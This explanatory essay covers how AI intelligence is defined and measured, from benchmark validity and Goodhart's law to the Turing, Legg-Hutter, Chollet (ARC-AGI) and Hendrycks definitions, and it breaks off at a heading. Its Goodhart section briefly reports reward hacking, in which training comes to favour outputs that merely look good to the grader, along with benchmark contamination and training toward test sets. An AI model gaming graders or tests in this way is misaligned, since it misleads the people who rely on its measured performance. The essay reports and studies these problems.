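# Defining intelligence in AI systems and choosing something measurable to stand for it

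## Measuring a quality that cannot be observed directly

Companies release new artificial intelligence (AI) models every few months, and each time people ask whether the new model is smarter than the last one. No test result can answer that question until someone ties "smarter" to something an observer can count. Suppose the new model gets more exam questions right than the old one, but also makes up an answer more often when it doesn't have one. Two people may agree about every answer both models gave and still disagree about whether the new model is better, because they mean different things by "smarter".

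Ordinary impressions are a poor substitute for measurement because AI models are uneven in ways people rarely are. *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), a workshop report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a model that solves a complex differential equation and then answers that 2.11 is greater than 2.9. A teacher who saw a student solve the equation would assume the student could also compare decimals.

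### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the models in question are language models, programs that take in text and compute how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. Developers start with a program whose predictions are useless, run it over an enormous amount of text, and adjust its internal settings to make the word that actually came next a little more likely. To write, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. At this stage it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further, on example answers and on grades for its own answers, until it reliably answers questions.

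Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, as its worked example. Testers give the model one problem at a time, and a script compares each final answer with the stored correct one. The score is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it answered correctly. When a task has no single correct answer, a person or another language model grades the output instead.

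A benchmark score depends on several small decisions about how the test is run. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They showed the models no worked examples, drew 1,000 questions from any benchmark that had more, and added instructions such as "Respond only with a number" so that a script could read the replies. Such instructions can lower a model's score. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) gives the example of a model that solves a logic puzzle but looks worse than it is because it gets the required answer format wrong.

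### Constructs, proxies and operational definitions

Psychologists call a quality like intelligence a construct, meaning that people can't observe it directly and have to infer it from what they can observe. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct, as accuracy on GSM8K does for mathematical reasoning.

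One way to handle a quality that cannot be observed directly is to give it an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman put the idea in its strongest form in 1927, writing that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). He accepted that laying down a ruler and timing a beam of light would then strictly give two different concepts of length, because they are different operations. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence this way in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* in 1923: "Intelligence is what the tests test."

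If everyone adopted a definition like Boring's, the question about the new model would be settled by which model scored higher. But nobody could then ask whether the test was any good, and every new test would define a new quality. Boring himself called the definition narrow and meant it as a starting point, and most philosophers and psychologists now regard the strict doctrine as extreme. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a researcher may measure an animal's hunger by the hours since its last meal, but that leaves out how much energy the animal has spent, which is part of what the researcher means by hunger. It is still useful to state exactly which procedure produced a number, without claiming that the procedure covers the whole concept.

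Proxies can also improve on the judgements that first justified them. Cronbach and Meehl give the thermometer as an example. People first trusted it because the height of the mercury roughly agreed with what felt hot. They later found that different observers got the same readings and that melting points were nearly constant, and eventually a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale was also first justified by its agreement with schoolteachers' opinions of their pupils, and psychologists later came to trust the score over the teachers. It is an open question whether any AI benchmark will improve on the judgements used to justify it. So far, no theory explains how benchmark scores relate to intelligence, as the particle theory explained how mercury's expansion relates to heat.

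### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give an example of poor construct validity: puzzle games on LinkedIn that tell players they are "smarter than 95% of CEOs" for finishing quickly. The journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922) that people take an intelligence test for something like a foot rule or a pair of scales because it gives a number.

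Strictly speaking, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on work tests, takes this point from the psychologist Samuel Messick, along with the two main ways he says an interpretation can go wrong. The test may leave out part of the construct, or something other than the construct may affect the scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an example of the second problem from tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions. On one set of airline-booking tasks, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

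Researchers look for four main kinds of evidence that a reading is sound:

- *Content validity*: the tasks cover the whole of what the test is about. A benchmark for using software tools lacks it if the script only checks whether each request to a tool went through.
- *Criterion validity*: scores agree with an outside standard that people care about directly. A medical exam would have it for AI if models with higher marks also turned out to be more help to doctors treating patients.
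- *Convergent validity*: scores agree with other tests of the same construct. Two reasoning benchmarks should put the same models in roughly the same order.
- *Discriminant validity*: scores do not agree too closely with tests of something else. A benchmark for social bias shouldn't rank models the way a reasoning benchmark does.

Intelligence has no accepted outside standard and no agreed list of tasks that would cover it, so tests of it depend heavily on convergent and discriminant evidence. Both kinds of evidence rely on correlations. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly and 0 when they have no straight-line relation. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), which set out the method, uses a "social intelligence" test as its classic example of failure. Three parts of the test correlated with one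 another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching part of an ordinary mental alertness test, so the test wasn't measuring a separate social kind of intelligence.

Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI. Reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other. BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, has items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. In one analysis, a shared answer format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

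Reasoning and knowledge may overlap because the labels are meaningless or because one general ability drives most of the scores. The study's main analysis did not correct for the second possibility. Either way, a gain on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of a gain in reasoning specifically.

### Goodhart's law

A proxy can work well for years and then fail because people start trying to improve the proxy itself. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in British monetary policy. As quoted in *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this to benchmarks.

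Suppose five candidates sit a 100-question maths test. In the table, ability is the percentage of all problems of this type that a candidate can solve, including those not on the test. Before coaching, scores match ability, give or take a little luck. Then the questions leak, and each candidate memorises some of the answers. They get all the memorised questions right, and their success rate on the rest matches their ability.

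| Candidate | Ability | Score before coaching | Answers memorised | Score after coaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 80% | 86 |
| B | 40 | 37 | 70% | 82 |
| C | 50 | 52 | 50% | 75 |
| D | 60 | 57 | 75% | 90 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 40% | 82 |

Coaching reduces the correlation between score and ability from 0.98 to exactly 0. The average score rises from 50 to 83, although nobody has got any better at maths. E, the strongest candidate, now ties with B. The correlation disappears completely because the weaker candidates mostly crammed harder. If cramming had nothing to do with ability, some of the correlation would remain. A fresh set of questions would produce a ranking close to the original one.

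The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that achievement tests can be valuable indicators under normal teaching but lose that value once scores become the goal of the teaching (quoted in Ravitch, 2012, *What Is Campbell's Law?*). According to *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, an article from the American educators' association ASCD, gains on high-stakes school tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests.

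Benchmark answers often leak into an AI model's training data without anyone cheating, because the questions are on public websites and developers collect training text from the web. Researchers call this contamination. Companies can also choose which results to report. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

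The same law applies to training, because the grades that developers use in further training are a proxy for what they want. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high grades usually go with real quality early on, but later the training favours outputs that look good to the grader without being good.

How badly optimising a measure can fail depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses G for the goal, M for the measure and ξ for the discrepancy between them. Repeatedly selecting for higher M also selects for large ξ. If extreme values of ξ are rare compared with extreme values of G, a very high M still usually means a high G. As extreme discrepancies become more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, and further optimisation is useless. In the worst cases the correlation turns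 negative, and raising M lowers G.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how much benchmark builders attend to any of this. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024, and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then screened out papers that did not mainly present a new benchmark, which left 522. (In a sample of 50 papers checked by hand, the screening had wrongly dropped one of the nine relevant ones.) Twenty-nine specialists reviewed the 522, kept 445, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

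Of the papers reviewed, 21.8% never defined the quality they set out to measure. Among those that did, 47.8% used a definition that the reviewers judged contested; "harmlessness" is a typical case. On those figures, only about two in five benchmarks have a stated definition that the field widely accepts. The appendix has different tallies, with 225 benchmarks marked contested, 203 widely agreed and 27 without a definition, but about half are still contested.

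Of the papers, 46.6% offered no evidence of validity, even though a paper counted as offering some if its authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, so in most of these papers a reader can't tell whether a lead is real or due to chance. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

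The exact percentages deserve little weight. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined its subject, barely better than chance for a yes-or-no question. They agreed 49% of the time on whether the definition was contested and 54% on whether the paper addressed validity. Still, if two specialists disagree about whether a paper defines its subject, the paper probably doesn't define it very well. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

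The review's treatment of GSM8K is more solid than the percentages because readers can check its reasoning. Bean and colleagues judge the benchmark generally valid as a measure of grade-school maths. They think contamination has probably helped raise scores over the years, since models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same type. They also wanted the benchmark's makers to explain how solving such problems relates to logical reasoning in general, because people often read the score as a measure of that broader ability.

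## Four definitions of intelligence

Four definitions of intelligence proposed between 1950 and 2025 are based, respectively, on how a system talks, how well it reaches its goals, how efficiently it learns, and how many of an educated adult's abilities it has. Each gives a strange result for at least one imaginable system.

### Indistinguishable conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He argued that if the meaning of "think" lay in how people ordinarily use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question, which he found absurd.

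A man, a woman and an interrogator play Turing's imitation game. The interrogator sits in another room and sends questions to the other two, whom he knows only as X and Y. He receives typed answers and has to say which player is the woman. The man tries to mislead him, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. For example, if interrogators pick the wrong player in 30 out of 100 games with a man, a machine matches him when they also pick the wrong player in 30 out of 100 games with it.

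The version people now call the Turing test is simpler. A judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, such as an hour, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that "intelligent" here means having thought or reason at all, so the test doesn't help to rank two machines that both pass. An intelligent machine might also fail because an odd style gives it away. Turing was willing to treat passing as enough for intelligence, but not as necessary.

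Judges can also be too easy to fool. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program found "father" and might reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

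Block therefore removes the judge. In his version, a system is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He assumes for the sake of argument that "sensible" can be defined without presupposing intelligence. The word "capacity" allows the definition to include people who are paralysed or who think it wiser to play dumb. He then describes a machine that meets this definition but, he thinks, has no intelligence at all.

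An hour's typing can produce only finitely many different conversations, because English has a finite number of words. Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list them all and store in a machine those in which one party always replies sensibly. To decide what counts as sensible, they might work out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on for the hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since one of the programmers thought of any clever pun it makes.

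Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn and took 30 turns. The programmers would have to store about 10⁹⁰ replies for the last turn alone, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block doesn't need anyone to build it, because he is testing a definition, and anyone who accepts that definition has to call the machine intelligent.

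One objection is that Block's argument would deny intelligence to every machine, since programmers are behind them all. Block replies that a machine with its own ways of learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence isn't merely its parents'. Others may object that he is changing the meaning of the word, because people normally judge intelligence by what someone says and does. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and simply passes each one's moves on to the other. Anyone who watched would take Jones for a genius but change their mind on learning the method, so the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that performance can mislead.

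He also counts minds that work quite differently from ours as intelligent, such as imagined Martians who write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy. He rules out only the table as a way of producing replies. He can't say exactly what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing, and he isn't sure what he would say if people turned out to work the same way.

A committed behaviourist can still call the table intelligent, but will then find it hard to explain what is wrong with Jones. For everyone else, the example counts against any definition based only on a system's output. Language models can reply to sentences that nobody has typed before, so they are not look-up tables. But a model that has memorised leaked benchmark answers gets the same score as if it had worked them out.

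### Achieving goals in many environments

Conversation is a poor test for a system that has no language. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition that would apply to any machine. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

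An agent, here, is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds. The two take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that the agent understands instructions, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do. Their measure is:

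Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- **π** (pi) is the agent: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
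- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on some fixed general-purpose computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

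The definition weights the environments because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments can't all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would count as wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in simple environments, so the weights raise its score.

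Two environments, adapted from Legg and Hutter, are enough to show the sum at work. In Two Coins, the environment tosses two fair coins each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads: 0, 1 or 2. In Alternate, the agent earns a reward whenever its guess differs from its previous guess. The rewards on offer are 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so the total never exceeds 1. (In Alternate they start with the second guess.)

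Steady is an agent that always guesses 1. It is right half the time in Two Coins, for an expected total of 0.5, and earns nothing in Alternate. Switcher guesses 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. It is right a quarter of the time in Two Coins, for an expected total of 0.25, and earns the full 1 in Alternate. Suppose the shortest program is 5 bits long for Two Coins and 2 bits for Alternate, though real programs would be much longer. The weights are then 1/32 for Two Coins and 1/4 for Alternate.

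- Steady: 1/32 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.016
- Switcher: 1/32 × 0.25 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.258

Switcher is the more intelligent of the two if these are the only environments. Over the full set E, specialists score poorly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, is superb in one fairly complicated environment and useless in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because that program gets at least a little reward in almost every environment. They don't know where people would rank. Much of the human brain processes information from the human senses, so a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms.

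Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on K, the length of an environment's shortest description, which no program can compute for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test and acknowledged that doing so "is not straightforward". Legg and Hutter had expected this difficulty and argued that it is better to define a concept cleanly and then accept that tests will fall short of it.

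The choice of reference machine is a worse problem, because it affects the definition itself. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference is never more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter concluded that the choice hardly matters, but every extra bit halves a weight, so a ten-bit difference can change a weight about a thousandfold. If a different reference machine needed 2 bits for Two Coins and 5 for Alternate, the ranking in the example would reverse.

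| Agent | Reward in Two Coins | Reward in Alternate | Υ if Alternate is simpler | Υ if Two Coins is simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| Switcher | 0.25 | 1 | 0.258 | 0.094 |

Hutter himself helped to show how much an agent's score can depend on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start with AIXI, an idealised agent that has the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They design an environment that gives a reward of 0 for ever if an agent opens with AIXI's first action and 1 for ever if it opens with anything else. Then they choose a new reference machine on which this environment is so simple that it takes up nearly all the weight. If it takes up 99%, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that opens differently scores at least 0.99. With a similar method, they find a machine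 on which doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter prove that whenever a rival does better than an agent in one computable environment, the agent does better than the rival in another. The weights therefore matter when comparing agents across all computable environments. If Two Coins and Alternate were the only environments, an agent that guessed 1 in Two Coins and kept switching in Alternate would beat both Steady and Switcher on either machine.

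They call their rigged machines unnatural, and the proof doesn't show that every sensible machine would give a wild ranking. But nobody has a good account of which machines are natural. One attempt sought a stable average based on how easily machines can simulate one another, but no such average exists. So someone has to choose the machine, and the formula doesn't determine the choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. It supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them by simplicity.

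Block's machine is a problem for this definition too. Leike and Hutter give later rewards less and less weight, so the early steps contribute nearly all of the score. A table that stores AIXI's actions for enough of those steps, and acts arbitrarily afterwards, will score almost as high as AIXI. Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on how an agent works inside, so the score doesn't distinguish the table from the planner whose actions the programmers copied into it.

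### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses built-in knowledge and practice to gain new skills, where the skills are worth having and the tasks call for some adaptation. He takes the system's history into account because, he argues, intelligence produces skill but is not the only way to produce it. Developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a given task by writing the solution into the program or by supplying unlimited practice.

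He measures three quantities for each task, all relative to the length of the shortest program that solves it well enough:

- **Priors** are how much of that solution the system already contains at the start. A value of 0 means none of it and 1 means all of it. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task barely counts.
- **Experience** is how much useful, new information the system receives while it learns. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing.
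- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of the solution the system would still have to work out, given what it contains at the start and the simplest program that gets all the practice examples right. If that program also passes the test, the difficulty is 0.

Leaving out some averaging, each task then contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems both reach a skill level valued at 1 on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs 0.3 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The other needs 0.7 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 0.75, which makes it half as intelligent on this task. The full formula averages over the courses of training a system might get and over all the tasks in a chosen range, with more weight on tasks that matter more.

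Chollet thinks the simplest program for past cases often throws away information that later cases need, whereas Legg and Hutter reward agents for preferring simple explanations. In his example of generalisation, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it gives the wrong answer for the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

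The two definitions also differ in the range of tasks they cover. Chollet rejects any universal scale because he thinks human intelligence is itself specialised. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest, and they can pack shapes in two dimensions but not in four. He therefore measures machines on tasks that matter to humans, and acknowledges that this choice is subjective. That is a weakness only if there is an objective alternative, and Leike and Hutter's result suggests that the universal formula isn't one.

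A system that has memorised every skill contains every solution at the start, so its priors are 1, there is nothing left to work out, and it scores 1 × 0 ÷ (1 + 0) = 0. Chollet accepts this result, but it is strange to say that a system that can do anything anyone asks has no intelligence. In practice, such a system would fail as soon as someone invented a task its makers hadn't thought of. If it had every skill, including skills for tasks nobody has invented yet, nobody could tell it from a perfect learner by testing it, and they would have to look at how it got its skills.

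In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker reasonably doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence comes down to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for people who build and test AI, not as the one true definition.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

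Chollet's formula relies on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He worked around this by writing puzzles for which everyone should start with roughly the same priors and get the same small amount of practice. He published them in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern, or to extend a diagonal line until it bounces off a red block. The test-taker then gets a new left-hand grid and has three tries to draw the right-hand one, choosing its size and getting every cell correct. The puzzles use no words or pictures of real things. They assume only what some psychologists think humans are born with: a sense of objects, goals, small numbers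 and basic geometry. Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 of them private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

He acknowledged that he had no measure of how difficult the generalisation was in any puzzle, and that he hadn't shown that a good score predicted anything outside the test. He also warned that there might be shortcuts.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) says developers have probably found a way to train for the private set, whether or not they meant to. A model can write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check its answers, and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, very little in the private set is new to it. As evidence, the paper quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test. The model used the standard ARC numbering for colours, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither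 ARC nor the numbering. This shows that the model had seen ARC data, but not how much of its score came from practice and how much from reasoning.

The foundation had already released harder puzzles of the same kind, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games and keeps 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to experiment to work out the rules, guess the goal, and then reach it. To keep the games different from one another, the designers considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

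The score measures how few actions a system needs compared with a human. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores each level by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. If the human took 10 actions and the AI took 20, the AI scores 25%. If the AI took 100, it scores 1%. Using fewer actions than the human earns a bonus of at most 15 percentage points. Later levels count for more, so a system that finishes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% on that game.

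The human figures come from 458 members of the public, who each played games they had never seen before. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. A typical person might not finish them all, and in one of the public games only two of 14 players did. The comparison figure for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A score of 100% is therefore better than an average member of the public would manage.

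ARC-AGI-3 measures experience, as Chollet defines it, well, because each action in a game is experience that the scorers can count. It doesn't measure priors. The scorers ignore the reasoning a model does between actions and subtract nothing for the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand. They rely on the games being new, so the official leaderboard excludes systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. In one early trial, researchers wrapped a model in software they had designed around a few of the public games. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

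### Matching a well-educated adult

Chollet tries to keep acquired knowledge out of the test, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a label for AI of roughly human breadth, and it has no agreed definition. The paper defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth. It leaves out physical skills and does not try to measure economic value.

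Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to decide which abilities to include. The theory is based on more than a century of human test results. Psychologists gave people many tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory sorts mental abilities into broad ones, such as memory and reasoning, and many narrower ones beneath them. Hendrycks and colleagues test ten of the broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and define an AGI as a system that scores 100%.

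| Domain (10% each) | A task of the kind it includes |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic up to calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words into alphabetical order |
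| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address that someone mentioned earlier in the day |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme |
| Speed | Copy out as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds |

Each domain divides further. The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are split into four for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know and believe, one for planning and one for adaptation. Adaptation means working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is close to what ARC-AGI-3 tests. So an ability at the centre of Chollet's definition is worth about one point in a hundred here. The memory retrieval domain includes four points for not making things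 up.

The framework from Hendrycks and colleagues describes kinds of tasks and gives examples, rather than setting fixed questions. Anyone can test a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Because the questions aren't fixed, it is hard for a developer to train on them, but two testers could choose different questions and get different scores for the same system.

It is less clear that the ten domains suit machines. They come from patterns in how people's abilities vary, and AI abilities may not vary in the same way. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks overlap, which is one reason for doubt. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, rather than deriving the weights from the theory.

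Those weights matter most for a capable system with no lasting memory. A system that earned full marks in nine domains and nothing for long-term memory storage would score 90%. Every morning it would have forgotten the previous day's conversations, its user's preferences and every correction anyone had given it. It wouldn't be an AGI, because that takes 100%, but 90% sounds close, and a person with the same impairment could hardly hold a job. A system that was perfect except that it couldn't process sound would score at most 88%, because memory for sounds is worth another two points under working memory. If testers multiplied the ten domain scores instead of adding them, both systems would get zero, which seems right for the one without memory but far too harsh for the deaf one. No single number handles both cases well, so the ten separate scores are more informative than the total. The memory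 case is realistic, since GPT-4 and GPT-5, the two OpenAI models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, both scored zero for long-term memory storage.

The forgetful system mostly does better under the other definitions. It could pass an hour-long Turing test, since it only has to remember the last hour. Chollet's formula doesn't lower its score for forgetting between tasks, because he assumes, for simplicity, that every system starts each new task with a blank memory. Legg and Hutter's formula does lower its score, but only in environments where something that happened long ago still affects the reward.

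### Three imagined systems

The table applies the four definitions to three systems. Block's look-up table contains sensible replies for every possible hour of typed conversation and nothing else. The fast learner can pick up almost any skill from a handful of examples but hasn't learned anything yet, including a language. The mathematician is an AI system that proves difficult theorems, talks fluently, and cites papers that don't exist.

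| Definition | Look-up table | Fast learner that knows nothing | Brilliant mathematician that invents citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable conversation (Turing) | Intelligent | Fails for now, which doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence | Intelligent, unless the judge checks the references |
| Goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Low, because it can only converse | High | Depends on how it does outside mathematics; false citations matter only where they cost it reward |
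| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Zero, because its makers supplied every reply | Very high | Depends on how much knowledge and practice it needed; false citations make no difference |
| An educated adult's abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Some marks for typed answers; none for sight, sound or lasting memory | Very low until someone teaches it | Full marks for mathematics; loses up to four points in a hundred for the citations |

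## Why agreement on a definition is hard

Two people could know everything about the look-up table, the fast learner and the mathematician and still disagree about which is the most intelligent. They would disagree partly about what matters, which no experiment can settle, and partly about facts, such as whether the abilities on the various lists tend to occur together.

### Choosing what matters

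Philosophers call a concept thick if it describes and evaluates at the same time. Someone who calls an act cruel says what kind of act it was and also condemns it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is thick too, like health and well-being. On this view, someone who calls behaviour intelligent is partly saying that it is worth being able to do.

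They find such judgements throughout the definitions of AGI. For example, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should have to go into an average American home and make coffee. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Google DeepMind researchers for grading AI systems, leaves out physical tasks without explaining why, so it counts most of a lawyer's work but hardly any of a plumber's. In the same year, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They admitted that those models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts, which implies that they considered these abilities less important.

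Even if "intelligent" simply describes an ability to reach goals, as when someone calls a burglar intelligent without praising burglary, deciding which goals and environments to test still involves values. *Levels of AGI*, for example, began as a neutral common language for comparing models. But Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that it rejected a rival test, in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because the test might introduce safety risks. Safety risks are a good reason not to build such a machine, but they don't show that a machine that passed would be unintelligent.

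The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that people would never stop disputing the proper use of some concepts, among them art and democracy. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he said that people use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can reasonably rank in different orders. One person calls a country democratic because voters can remove its government, and another because ordinary citizens take part in decisions. Neither is mistaken about the country or about English. Gallie also required that the people in the dispute trace their usage to an example they all accept. Intelligence fits this description well, with human beings as the accepted example.

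Gallie believed that no argument could end such a dispute for good, though an argument could still give someone a good reason to change sides. If he was right, nobody will ever prove that one definition of intelligence is correct, but measurement is still possible. People also disagree about what health is, for instance about whether a deaf person is unhealthy, and doctors still take blood pressure and agree on the reading. Choosing what to measure and how much weight to give it requires a value judgement, but after that the result is a matter of fact.

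The weights matter in comparing two models only when each model is better than the other at something, and how often that happens has to be measured.

### One ability or many

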